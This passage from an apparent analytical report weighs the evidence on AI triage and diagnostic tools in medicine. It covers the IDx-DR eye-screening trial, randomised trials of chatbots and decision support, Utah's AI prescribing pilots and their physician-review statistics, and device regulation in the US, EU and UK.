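The third column matters more than the second. IDx-DR's estimated sensitivity beat the 85% goal, but the statistical test only had to rule out a true sensitivity below 75%. Verily's team applied a stricter rule to its assistant, requiring the whole interval to meet the goal. Under that rule, IDx-DR would have passed on specificity and failed on sensitivity. It missed 25 of the 198 people with more than mild disease.

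Missing one case in eight was nonetheless defensible. Judged by the photographs, IDx-DR caught 37 of the 38 people with sight-threatening disease, so most of its misses were milder cases. American guidelines recommend yearly checks for people with little or no retinopathy, so a missed case could be caught at the next one. The existing service was also weak, since fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as they should, and in earlier studies ophthalmologists caught 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same standard. If half of patients attend and the specialist catches 73% of cases among them, the service finds only about 37% of all cases.

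Abràmoff and colleagues accounted for nearly all participants. Of the 892 people who completed the procedures, 40 had no complete grading from the reading centre. If the AI was wrong about all 40, its sensitivity would fall to 80.7%, still well above the 75% threshold. The AI could not get a usable image for another 33 people, ten of whom had the disease. Counting only those ten as misses would give a sensitivity of about 83%.

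Black participants made up 47% of the people without an analysable result but 28% of those in the analysis. The researchers report no significant difference by race, but a simple comparison of the two percentages does show one. A system can be equally accurate for all the groups it assesses and still fail to assess some of them more often.

An almost identical version had missed 3% of cases in the laboratory, compared with about 13% in primary care. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the difference to lower-quality photographs, a less selected group of patients and, above all, a better reference standard. The experts in the laboratory had judged the same images as the AI, but in the trial they saw more than twice as much of the retina, including damage outside the AI's images. Doctors who score a triage system from its transcript alone give it the same advantage the AI had in the laboratory,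 because they can't know what the patient didn't mention.

The FDA authorised IDx-DR in 2018, and its maker has since renamed it LumineticsCore, according to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports the manufacturer's figure of more than 1,000 clinics using it. That figure is evidence of demand, but it would not reveal a fall in accuracy after the launch. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a new study that the developer ran at eight clinics in 2023 for a version with a cheaper handheld camera that captures less of the retina.

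Results for rival eye-screening systems are encouraging. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* cites a study in which EyeArt caught 95.7% of the cases needing referral across 30,405 screening episodes in England. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, report three trials of another system, AEYE-DS, in more than 1,200 patients.

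### Why one image is easier than any symptom

In the eye trial, researchers could find out the right answer for almost every participant during the same visit, whatever the AI's result, but in triage the right answer may become clear only days later.

The disease was also common. About a quarter of the participants had it, partly because halfway through, the researchers deliberately recruited people with poorly controlled diabetes. If only 1% of patients were urgent cases, finding 198 of them would take about 19,800 patients instead of 819. Those 198 would be spread over heart attacks, sepsis, ectopic pregnancies and many other conditions. If 50 equally common emergencies made up that 1%, a trial would need 990,000 patients to get 198 cases of each.

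IDx-DR also checks whether its input is adequate. If a photograph is blurred, the software prompts for another, and after enough failures it gives no diagnosis. A chatbot has no comparable check for whether the patient has left out the decisive symptom.

Finally, the task was deliberately narrow. The trial excluded anyone with persistent vision loss, blurred vision or floaters, since people with symptoms need a doctor, not a screening test. The system also screened for only one disease. Of 26 participants with possible signs of macular degeneration, another cause of sight loss, it flagged 13, and only for suspected retinopathy. That is acceptable for a test meant only to detect retinopathy. A triage system, by contrast, is for people with symptoms, so missing a stroke would be unacceptable even if its developers had validated it only for chest infections.

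Developers could get closer to the eye trial by validating triage one complaint at a time, starting with those that a test can quickly confirm or rule out. Suspected urinary infection would be a reasonable candidate. But the software would already have to perform triage to recognise which patients have that complaint and nothing more dangerous.

### What the randomised trials measured

Randomised trials can test whether AI changes what happens to patients, because random assignment makes the groups similar in everything except the use of AI. Several trials from 2025 and 2026 tested conversational or diagnostic AI in real care, but most measured convenience.

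In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China. Before seeing a specialist, some talked to PreA, a chatbot that takes a history, suggests diagnoses and tests, and writes the doctor a report. PreA cut the average consultation from 4.41 to 3.14 minutes, though doctors spent about 11 more seconds reading. It worked as well when patients used it alone as when staff helped them, so services may be able to use such a tool without extra staff.

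The doctors rated PreA's reports at 3.69 out of 5 for helping to coordinate care, compared with 1.73 in the control group. But the control group's "report" gave only the patient's age and sex, so almost any history would have been more useful. Experts also rated PreA's reports higher in quality than the doctors' own notes. That comparison excluded cases where PreA and the doctor disagreed, which are the most likely to contain PreA's errors, and included cases where the doctor had written nothing. The trial didn't measure harm. Consultations were 29% shorter, which may mean that they were more efficient or that doctors stopped asking questions too early.

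*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues at Google, 2026) compared an AI agent that guides people through preparing for an appointment with a plain chatbot built on the same model. In a survey afterwards, 73.8% of the agent's users felt prepared, compared with 57.0% of the chatbot's users. The researchers randomised 5,960 people, but only 802 had a conversation that entered the analysis, and the survey covers about half of those conversations. Clinicians reviewed some of the transcripts for safety, and their ratings did not correlate significantly with the patients' ratings, so patient satisfaction is poor evidence that the advice was good.

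The trial that did measure harm, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues' *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, took place in 16 Kenyan clinics run by Penda Health, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma see most patients. The researchers randomly gave 52 of the 103 officers AI Consult, a tool built on GPT-4o that reads the notes as the officer types and warns of possible mistakes in green, yellow or red. Research assistants telephoned patients after three and 14 days and lost touch with fewer than 1%, so following up nearly everyone who goes home is feasible.

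The main outcome was treatment failure, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, having a diagnosis missed, or dying. Physicians who didn't know which group a patient was in judged each possible case. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjusting for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The direction probably changed because the two groups of officers were spread unevenly across the clinics. The confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show a benefit.

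It did not show equal safety either. The researchers estimate that AI Consult's effect lies between 13 fewer and one more treatment failure per 1,000 patients, which is reassuring, but they had not planned a non-inferiority test. Fourteen patients died or were admitted to hospital in the group with the AI, compared with 17 in the group without it. Those numbers are compatible with anything from a 70% reduction in the odds to a near doubling. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest difference in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

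*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study of an almost identical tool at the same company, had much more impressive results. Clinicians with the AI made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. In the trial, too, reviewers rated the notes of officers with AI Consult as better. But the notes may have improved without the care improving, since officers could copy the AI's text into them. It is also possible that care did improve but had little room to change outcomes, because most primary care patients recover anyway.

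The officers also often didn't fully follow the advice. Physicians reviewed 1,000 of the red warnings and considered 92% of the AI's responses safe and appropriate, but officers fully followed only 19.5% of them. The reviewers judged the officers' choice to follow or ignore the advice unjustified in 72% of cases. The trial therefore measured the effect of offering advice to clinicians. Letting the AI decide could have a better or worse effect. The 4% of responses that the reviewers considered unsafe to some degree would matter much more if no officer could overrule them.

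| Trial | What it compared | Main measures | Harm to patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreA, China (Tao and colleagues) | Chatbot's report or only age and sex | Consultation time, doctors' and patients' ratings | Not measured |
| Visit preparation, US (Tan and colleagues) | Guided agent or plain chatbot | Feeling prepared, satisfaction | Clinicians rated the text's safety |
| SymptomAI, US (Breda and colleagues) | Five versions of the same AI | Diagnostic accuracy | Not measured |
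| AI Consult, Kenya (Agweyu and colleagues) | Clinicians with or without AI advice | Treatment failure within 14 days | Measured, but too few serious events |

Google is also comparing its AI with standard practice. In *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, Schaekermann and Chen (2026) announced a trial with Included Health, an American provider of online care. Google's *AMIE for disease management in Nature* reports that a nationwide study of virtual care has since launched. Schaekermann and Chen promise evidence on the AI's "capabilities and limitations" but don't name a main outcome. If that outcome is satisfaction or the quality of the conversation, the trial will repeat what smaller studies have already found.

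None of the four completed trials tested an AI that decided how soon a patient would be seen. Such a trial would need far more patients than 16 clinics can supply, but the expansion of AI triage in the NHS App could provide them. If NHS England chose at random which practices got the tool first, researchers could compare emergency admissions and deaths between all patients registered at the early and late practices, including those who never opened the app. Clinicians could keep checking the AI's decisions at first, and the trial would still show whether the new service as a whole was safer than the old one.

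## Working without a clinician's check

In most of the studies with real patients, a clinician could still overrule the AI. The sixth premise of the argument for replacement is that the results hold without that check. Use of the AI still counts as unsupervised if a clinician reads the case only after the decision has taken effect. The clinician may then correct the decision, but the patient may already have taken the medicine or gone to bed with chest pain.

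The US state of Utah is removing the clinician's check in steps. Its AI office can relax a licensing rule for one company for up to a year, with two possible extensions. The state allows AI to renew existing prescriptions and, since October 2026, to issue new ones for acne. Utah has set numerical thresholds for when a clinician may stop checking, though for prescribing rather than triage.

| | Review before the decision takes effect | Review of every case afterwards | Review of a sample |
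|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised use? | No | Yes | Yes |
| What the review can do | Stop an error before it reaches the patient | Correct an error late | Estimate how common errors are |
| Acne pilot (Nolla Health) | First 100 patients | Up to the 500th patient, at least weekly | 10% each month |
| Renewal pilot (Doctronic) | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% each month |

The acne figures come from ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), which also reports that two physicians must independently approve each of the first 100 patients' prescriptions. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* puts the second stage at about 500 more patients, which would make about 600 in all. The renewal figures come from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office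 of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The state has since tightened the first step by requiring 250 reviewed prescriptions for each group of medicines.

### Why supervised results may not carry over

Reviewers correct some of an AI's errors, and a study's results can hide those corrections. Suppose an AI misses six of 100 urgent cases and a nurse catches four of the six. A study of patients' outcomes would find two missed cases, but the same software would miss six without the nurse. Even researchers who look for corrections may undercount them. In the Boston study of AMIE, supervisors stopped no chats but added remarks for three patients, so a count of stopped chats alone would leave out those remarks.

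Patients are also hard to track once the system sends them home. Under the renewal agreement, Doctronic must report any harm to a patient "of which Participant becomes aware". Someone who faints on a renewed blood pressure drug and goes to the nearest hospital may never tell the company. In the company's records, that case would look the same as a correct renewal.

An AI can also miss relevant facts because nobody asked about them. Doctronic's system questions the patient and checks a national record of dispensed medicines. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what that record lacks, including recent blood results, blood pressure readings and hospital notes, and concedes that such information matters most in chronic disease, which the pilot treats. Drug Topics (2026) quotes the objection that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of a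 patient who wants more lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure, but the AI can't. A physician who reviews the case before the prescription goes out can at least notice a missing test result and ask for it.

A rare fault may not show up until the service is large. If a fault affects one request in 10,000, a test on 500 patients has only a 5% chance of including it. At the volume of online requests that English practices received in October 2025, it would affect about 830 patients a month. Clinicians reviewing each case could notice the fault in any of those patients, but without their review the service depends on complaints to find it.

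The system may also change once the reviews are over. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare, in *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals after physicians judged some of its decisions too cautious. That may be sensible, but the physicians reviewed the earlier, more cautious version.

### What Utah's reviewers found

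During the renewal pilot's first five months, a physician reviewed every case. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and handed the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. They considered 69% of the hand-overs appropriate and 31% overcautious. For 1,000 requests, those percentages give:

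| | Physician saw no need for further checks | Physician saw a need | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI recommended renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| AI handed over | 87 | 193 | 280 |

By this count, the AI handed over 193 of the 258 requests that needed a physician's attention, or 75%. But a second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned and disagreed with the first in most cases. At least one of the two approved 97% of the recommended renewals. If only the remaining 3% count as errors, the AI handed over about 90% of the requests that needed attention.

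The 97% agreement rate is probably too high. The second physicians re-examined only the renewals that the first had questioned, so their opinions could raise the rate but never lower it. A fair procedure would also send them some renewals that the first physician had approved. The acne pilot needs 95% agreement to move to its next stage, so a system with Doctronic's results would advance if judged by the 97% figure but not by the 91% figure.

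Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing, though the state has started an independent review. In an update about three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious safety incidents. It rated disagreements between the AI and physicians as "minor-to-moderate risk" or lower, and noted that there was no robust evidence of benefit yet. These results are encouraging, but they describe an AI working under physician review.

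### How much Utah's reviews can detect

By the rule of three, the error rate could still be as high as about 0.6% after 500 cases without an error, and about 3% after the first 100. For each of Doctronic's groups of medicines, the limit is 1.2% after 250 reviews without an error. These figures assume that reviewers recognise every error they see. If they recognise only half, the error rate could be as high as 1.2% after 500 reviews in which they found no error.

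An error rate of 0.6% may be acceptable for acne. TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026) reports that the AI can choose from only eight treatments and that, according to Nolla's chief executive, their side effects are limited to skin irritation or dryness. For 8.3 million triage requests a month, the same rate would mean about 50,000 errors. Also, 500 patients would be far too few to test for missed emergencies, because if 1% were urgent, the test would include only five such cases.

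Reviewing a sample is a weak way to find rare errors. If a physician reads a random 10% of cases, the chance that the sample includes at least one of k errors is 1 − 0.9ᵏ. There must be seven errors for an even chance of including one, and 29 for a 95% chance. With a 5% sample, which the renewal agreement permits, a 95% chance requires 59 errors. The acne pilot partly makes up for this by having a physician also read every case with a side effect or a hand-over. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that a severe adverse event brings back full physician review immediately. This is a good rule for rare harms because it applies before there are enough cases to measure a rate, but it works only if someone reports the harm.

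The two accounts of Doctronic's second phase also differ on how many cases physicians review. Under the agreement, physicians review every case for the next 1,000 patients, whereas Fierce Healthcare describes a 10% sample. If the reviewers found no errors, full review would rule out an error rate above about 0.3%, but a sample of 100 would rule out only a rate above 3%.

### Smart Triage and DERM

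In English general practice, Smart Triage already books many patients without staff reading their requests first. iatroX's *Rapid Health Smart Triage Review (2026)* reports that the software allocated 91% of appointments at one practice, the Groves Medical Centre, with no staff involvement. The figure comes from a before-and-after evaluation by the consultancy Unity Insights between October 2023 and February 2024. At another practice, patients booked 82% of Smart Triage appointments straight after the online assessment, according to Health Tech World's *Practice provides a step-change improvement to patient access with Rapid Health*.

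The 91% measures how much work the software took over, not how often it was right. It is also a share of appointments, but iatroX, which promotes its own software for GPs, later treats it as a share of all requests. Patients the system directs to self-care get no appointment, so the figure may leave them out, and they are the ones no clinician would see.

Urgent same-day requests at the practice fell from 62% to 19% of all requests. iatroX takes this as proof that the system correctly recognised most of the supposedly urgent requests as routine, but the same fall would occur if the system were missing urgent cases. The requests may well have been routine, since patients who can get an appointment only by calling it urgent will tend to do so. Per 1,000 requests, 430 fewer were for the same day. If the system was wrong about only 2% of those, about nine patients would have waited when they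 needed to be seen that day. Building Better Healthcare's *NHS study reveals 73% reduction in GP practice waiting times* says the evaluators assessed acceptability, implementation, effectiveness and health inequalities. To find out whether the system missed urgent cases, they would need to follow up the 430. iatroX mentions a registered study across 40 practices, which would be large enough to begin that work.

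Smart Triage's developer, Rapid Health (2026), says that clinicians define the tool's urgency rules and that its clinical logic is maintained centrally. A gap in those rules, or a fix for it, would therefore reach every practice using the tool at once.

DERM, an AI system used in the NHS, has the narrower job of assessing images of skin lesions, as IDx-DR does with images of the eye. A biopsy can establish the correct diagnosis for any lesion that a surgeon removes, but surgeons rarely remove the ones DERM classifies as harmless. If no dermatologist looks at those either, a missed melanoma may be found only after it has grown. A service that drops the dermatologist's check would need to re-examine some of the patients DERM had cleared, or look for them later in cancer records.

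### Substitutes for the check

Developers can replace part of the clinician's check with fixed red-flag rules. In the acne pilot, the system must stop if the patient is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne, and a single missed stop blocks progress to the next stage. Testers can check such rules one by one. There is decent evidence that rules catch the dangers their writers foresaw. The scripted call handlers at NHS 111 missed far fewer very urgent patients than the clinicians, although more of their patients went to hospital needlessly. The rule-based Swedish symptom checker also gave mostly safe advice, but two of the four cases it got wrong involved questions that nobody had written. A pregnancy rule also can't protect a patient who doesn't know she is pregnant.

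A system can also hand uncertain cases over to a clinician, provided it can detect when it is likely to be wrong. AMIE's confidence was unrelated to its accuracy, so an LLM's own confidence may be a poor trigger. Doctronic's system uses more concrete triggers, such as conflicting information or signs of a complication from the medicine. Doctronic's physicians judged that it handed over 75–90% of the cases that needed it, but 28% of all requests took up a physician's time. The Utah office wants companies to gain nothing by handing over fewer cases. That will be hard to achieve, since a company that charges $4.99 a month and offers physicians at no extra cost saves money whenever its AI handles a case without one.

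Another substitute is advice on when to return, such as "call again if the fever lasts another day". This advice is easy to give, but it only works if patients follow it, and many users of the American COVID-19 tool did not follow its advice. Patients who return also need a fresh assessment, so they should probably see a person instead of the same AI.

Follow-up contact doesn't rely on the patient to take the first step. Nolla's patients have weekly check-ins, and those who aren't improving go to a clinician. The Kenyan trial showed that it is possible to telephone nearly everyone, at least with research staff to make the calls. Timing the calls is harder. In the telephone service whose under-triage rate kept rising over a week of follow-up, a single call the next day would have come too early for about a third of the cases. Follow-up is a good safety net for acne but a poor one for emergencies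 such as stroke, where a call the next day would be far too late.

### The case for removing the check

The companies and Utah's regulators mostly argue that care is scarce. Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI office, told KSL that Utah has too few health workers, long waits and high prices. The office's memorandum cites an estimate that 22.1% of adults in the state have no primary care provider. Nolla's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, asks whether dermatologists should spend their time on basic acne or on melanoma. Some in the industry go much further, including a wearables executive who predicts "completely autonomous self-driving doctors" (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *AI is coming for primary care*).

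Delay does cause harm. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the US to patients not taking their medicines, and about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription. He includes being unable to afford the medicine in that difficulty, which a faster renewal wouldn't solve.

Most of the delay comes from waiting for an appointment, not from the clinician's check. If an AI collected the history and a physician approved the result the same day, the patient would avoid nearly all of the wait. Dropping the approval would then save the patient a few hours and the physician a few minutes. Those minutes add up in a large service. At two minutes each, reviewing 8.3 million requests a month would take about 277,000 hours, the full working time of some 1,800 clinicians. Saving clinicians' time is therefore a much stronger reason to drop the check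 than reducing delay, and it is strongest for national services such as the NHS App.

Supporters also argue that the check is often a formality. According to the Utah memorandum, covering clinicians commonly approve renewals from a queue with little individual review, though precise data are limited. Verily's study offers some support, because physicians accepted the AI's list of possible conditions much more often than their own independent lists overlapped with it. Even allowing for the scoring method, this suggests that reviewers accept a plausible answer more readily than they would produce it themselves. In Utah, however, the first physician questioned 9% of recommended renewals, so those reviewers did not treat the check as a formality.

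Clinicians can also overrule an AI that is right, as the Kenyan officers seem to have done with many of its red warnings. Suppose the AI is wrong in a share e of cases, the reviewer catches a share c of those errors, and the reviewer wrongly overturns a share w of the correct decisions. The error rate after review is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w,

so the check reduces errors only if ec is greater than (1 − e)w. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time and the reviewer catches half of its errors, the reviewer must overturn fewer than 2.6% of the correct decisions to do any good. If the AI is wrong only 1% of the time, the limit falls to 0.5%. A check that helps with a mediocre system can therefore make a very good one worse.

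### The case for keeping it

Utah's Medical Licensing Board has been the most prominent opponent. In April 2026, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter urging the state to suspend the renewal pilot, arguing that renewing a prescription requires reassessment and clinical judgement. Officials refused, saying in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician still reviewed every refill. That was a fair answer for the first phase, but the pilot is meant to remove that review. The board and the AI office have since formed a joint working group.

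Critics also worry about who is responsible for mistakes. TechTarget cites the Stanford researcher Michelle Mello, who considers the contract unclear about Doctronic's responsibility for injuries. She also warns that companies may later change an accepted tool with much less scrutiny. In its terms of service, Doctronic claimed that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months' fees. The AI office proposed deleting the waiver and lifting the cap for renewals. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which covers acne, forbids such disclaimers from the start.

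Every prescription in the pilots carries a licensed physician's name, even if no physician has read it. An injured patient can therefore hold someone responsible, but a physician who never read the prescription had no chance to prevent the error. This makes accountability a good argument for insurance and clear contracts, but a weaker one for having a clinician check each case.

Rare and unusual illness is a better reason to keep a clinician's check, because a clinician may recognise something that the developers never tested. But a single reviewer is a limited safeguard. The physicians also disagreed about most of the cases that Verily's assistant missed, so a reviewer would often be uncertain about the same patients as the AI.

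In the Health Foundation's survey, many patients wanted a clinician's check. Yet iatroX reports that 69% of patients at another practice, Manor Court Surgery, preferred automated triage to the previous system. Both results can hold, because a patient may dislike the old telephone queue and still want a person to look at the AI's decision. Utah respects patients' wishes by letting them ask for a physician at any time without explaining why, but a patient whom the AI has wrongly reassured has little reason to ask.

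### Checking only some decisions

A service can keep the clinician's check for some patients and drop it for others. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the system under-triaged 60, of whom 57 were among the 337 it sent to self-care. A clinician who reviewed only the self-care decisions would read about a third of the cases, including 95% of the under-triaged ones. But three of the four emergencies that the system missed were among the patients with appointments, so the service would still need red-flag rules and short waits for those patients.

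The service could also let the reviewer raise the urgency level but not lower it. A careless reviewer could then cause needless appointments but no new missed cases. If the reviewer caught half of the 57 and wrongly raised 2% of the other 280, about 28 patients would get the care they needed and about six would get needless appointments.

Such a check would use up only part of the time saved. At two minutes each, the 337 reviews would take about 11 hours. If the 280 patients who belong in self-care would otherwise have had ten-minute appointments, keeping nearly all of them at home would save about 46 hours.

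## What regulators require before and after approval

When no clinician checks a triage decision, the patient depends on whatever testing the law required of the software. The required testing can range from almost none to a great deal, depending largely on how the developer describes the product.

### How the intended use decides the rules

Under American, European and British law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical use such as diagnosing, treating or monitoring disease. The same language model can therefore be a device in one product and not in another.

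| What the software is for | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising a patient's message for a clinician | Usually not a device | Depends how far it interprets the message | Usually not a device |
| Suggesting an urgency level to a clinician | Exempt if the clinician can check the reasoning | Device, with outside review | Device, often without outside review |
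| Telling a patient how urgently to seek care | Device, but the regulator may not enforce the rules | Device, with outside review | Device, often without outside review |

Developers therefore have a reason to describe a product modestly. OpenAI says ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment, but it will tell users whether to go to hospital, which allowed Ramaswamy and colleagues to test its triage. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that commercial chatbots fall outside the FDA's remit, and quoted the lawyer Suzanne Levy Friedman saying most generative AI tools are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space".

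An "information only" label does not by itself determine how regulators treat software. EU law takes the intended purpose from advertising as well as from the label and instructions, and American regulators can also consider how a company markets its product. The label therefore gives little protection to a company that sells its software to GP practices as a way to sort patients. It gives more to the maker of a general chatbot, who can say that users chose to ask about symptoms such as chest pain.

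Accounts differ on whether the NHS App's triage tool only summarises requests for a clinician or also directs patients itself, and this may determine whether it is regulated as a medical device. Britain's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), recently ruled on a similar distinction for software that listens to consultations. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, products that only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review are not medical devices. By analogy, the NHS tool might fall outside device law if it only summarised requests, but would almost certainly be covered if it sent patients straight to a pharmacy.

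### The United States

The FDA has three main routes to market for medical devices. For 510(k) clearance, a developer must show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. De Novo classification is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, and the riskiest devices need full premarket approval. The eye-screening system IDx-DR took the De Novo route, after which rivals could seek 510(k) clearance by comparison with it. An LLM that triages any symptom has no predecessor to compare with, so its developer would probably need De Novo classification or premarket approval, with the clinical evidence that route requires.

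Many symptom checkers have avoided all three. A 2016 law exempts some decision-support software, but only if it advises a health professional who can independently review the basis for the advice. The FDA loosened its guidance on this exemption in January 2026, but software that advises patients still doesn't qualify. Under a separate policy, however, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that uses a questionnaire about symptoms to recommend a type of health care facility. That policy dates from when symptom checkers were rule-based, and the FDA probably didn't have LLM chatbots in mind.

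In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA asks developers seeking authorisation for AI products to describe their training and test data, report performance in relevant patient groups, and explain how they will monitor for declining performance. The FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but as of September 2026 none used generative AI, so there is no precedent for an LLM triage system.

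The agency began to address this gap in August 2026 with a discussion paper. In it, the agency assesses risk on two scales, as Lenz explains in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026). The first is the harm that a wrong output could cause. The second is what the software does, which ranges from offering information to directing someone to act, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting alone. Arnold & Porter (2026) cite software that tells a patient to seek emergency care as an example of the more directive kind. Software that books the appointment, as Smart Triage does, would be higher on this scale. The agency also suggests stricter controls for patient-facing tools because patients are less able to spot errors (Applied Clinical Trials, *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026).

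The FDA is considering a "competency-based" evaluation modelled on how doctors qualify. A system would first take benchmark tests. Developers would then confirm the results clinically, for example with real patients' past messages, actors playing patients, a silent trial in which the system's output doesn't affect care, or a prospective study. Researchers already follow a similar sequence, but the FDA is asking the public how large the studies should be and what they should measure. Lenz objects that the proposal also skips a more basic step, explaining how developers should derive the pass mark.

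The paper's most important idea is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has offered this trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice. For triage, the value of the trade depends on the monitoring, which has trouble detecting missed emergencies.

The ideas in FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* are not yet policy. The paper states that it is not even draft guidance, and it leaves open whether the agency has the legal authority to carry them out. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that more than 500 comments gave conflicting advice. Meanwhile, the TEMPO pilot exempts some digital products, including generative ones, from premarket authorisation while their makers collect data from real use.

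Utah's staged pilots use waivers to relax the state's licensing rules, but a state can't exempt a company from federal device law. States license doctors and the FDA regulates devices, which is awkward for AI because software that does a doctor's job arguably fits both categories. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question how far the FDA's authority extends over such products.

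### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation is stricter about software than American practice or British law. Its Rule 11 puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in at least class IIa. The class rises to IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm a patient, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Read literally, the rule would put most triage systems in class III, since any of them could miss a heart attack. The EU's official guidance softens the rule by making the class also depend on how much the software's output determines care. Triage counts as driving care rather than deciding it, which points to class IIb for a service open to people with life-threatening conditions.

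An independent "notified body" must review any product in class IIa or above before it is sold. The developer has to show that the output is medically meaningful, that the software produces it reliably, and that the software works in the intended patients. A class IIb product also needs an updated safety report every year. But the law sets no maximum miss rate and doesn't always require a new clinical study, so two notified bodies could accept quite different evidence. Some older products have until the end of 2028 to comply, provided their makers don't significantly change the design or purpose, which gives developers a reason to leave old symptom checkers as they are.

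The EU's AI Act adds a second set of duties for "high-risk" systems, which include "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". Software that ranks patients in an emergency department clearly qualifies. An app that triages GP requests is harder to classify, because its most important task is finding emergencies but most of its users don't have one. Either way, AI in any medical device that needs a notified body's review is high-risk.

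The route affects when these duties apply. The Act originally applied them to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed applying the Act to medical devices only indirectly, which would narrow the second route.

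The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have risk management, suitable data, automatic logs and human oversight. Oversight means that people can understand the system's output, override it and stop the system. The Act does not require someone to approve each case, so unsupervised triage is possible, though a service would have to show that its staff could step in when something went wrong.

### The United Kingdom

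Great Britain still uses rules derived from the EU's older, more lenient directives. Many triage and symptom-checking products fall into Class I, the lowest risk class. The manufacturer must hold clinical evidence and register the product with the MHRA, but it declares for itself that the product meets the requirements, and nobody else examines the evidence before patients use it. The same product can therefore need independent review in the EU but not in Great Britain. Northern Ireland follows the EU's rules.

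The NHS adds two clinical-safety standards, DCB0129 for the manufacturer and DCB0160 for the organisation that uses the software. Each party must appoint a senior clinician as clinical safety officer, keep a hazard log and write a safety case that explains how it has reduced the risks. This means a practice has to consider what happens if, say, the system fails to recognise sepsis. However, a manufacturer or practice can list a missed emergency as a hazard and red-flag rules as the remedy without ever measuring how often those rules fail. Neither standard requires a comparison with clinicians or sets a non-inferiority margin.

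The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that 73% of the 761 respondents to the commission's call for evidence did not think the current framework was enough to ensure safety and performance.

The Commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. It criticised self-declaration directly, concluding that the risks and benefits of many Class I products are poorly understood and that some need more than registration before use. As MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) describes, the Commission also wants:

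- staged authorisation, likened to the L-plates that British learner drivers display, in which a new model works under close supervision before it earns fuller approval
- continuous monitoring in real use, instead of reliance on a single approval
- a public way to look up the safety record of a particular device, including adverse incidents
- stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA, which according to HTN would include fines.

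Staged authorisation suits triage well in principle, but its value depends on the test at the end of the learner stage. If 1% of patients are urgent, ruling out a miss rate above 1% would take about 30,000 patients with no urgent case missed. The NHS App expansion could supply that many. If each of the first 200,000 patients used the tool once, about 2,000 would be urgent. That would be enough to measure a 5% miss rate to within one percentage point, provided the NHS followed those patients up.

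The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, but accepting them did not change the law. MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) sets out what comes next:

| Step | Due |
|---|---|
| Draft guidance on managing changes to AI devices | December 2026 |
| Plan and timetable for all 44 recommendations | Spring 2027 |
| Consultation on which AI products are devices, and in which class | Starts in 2027 |
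| Staged authorisation | Under exploration, no date |

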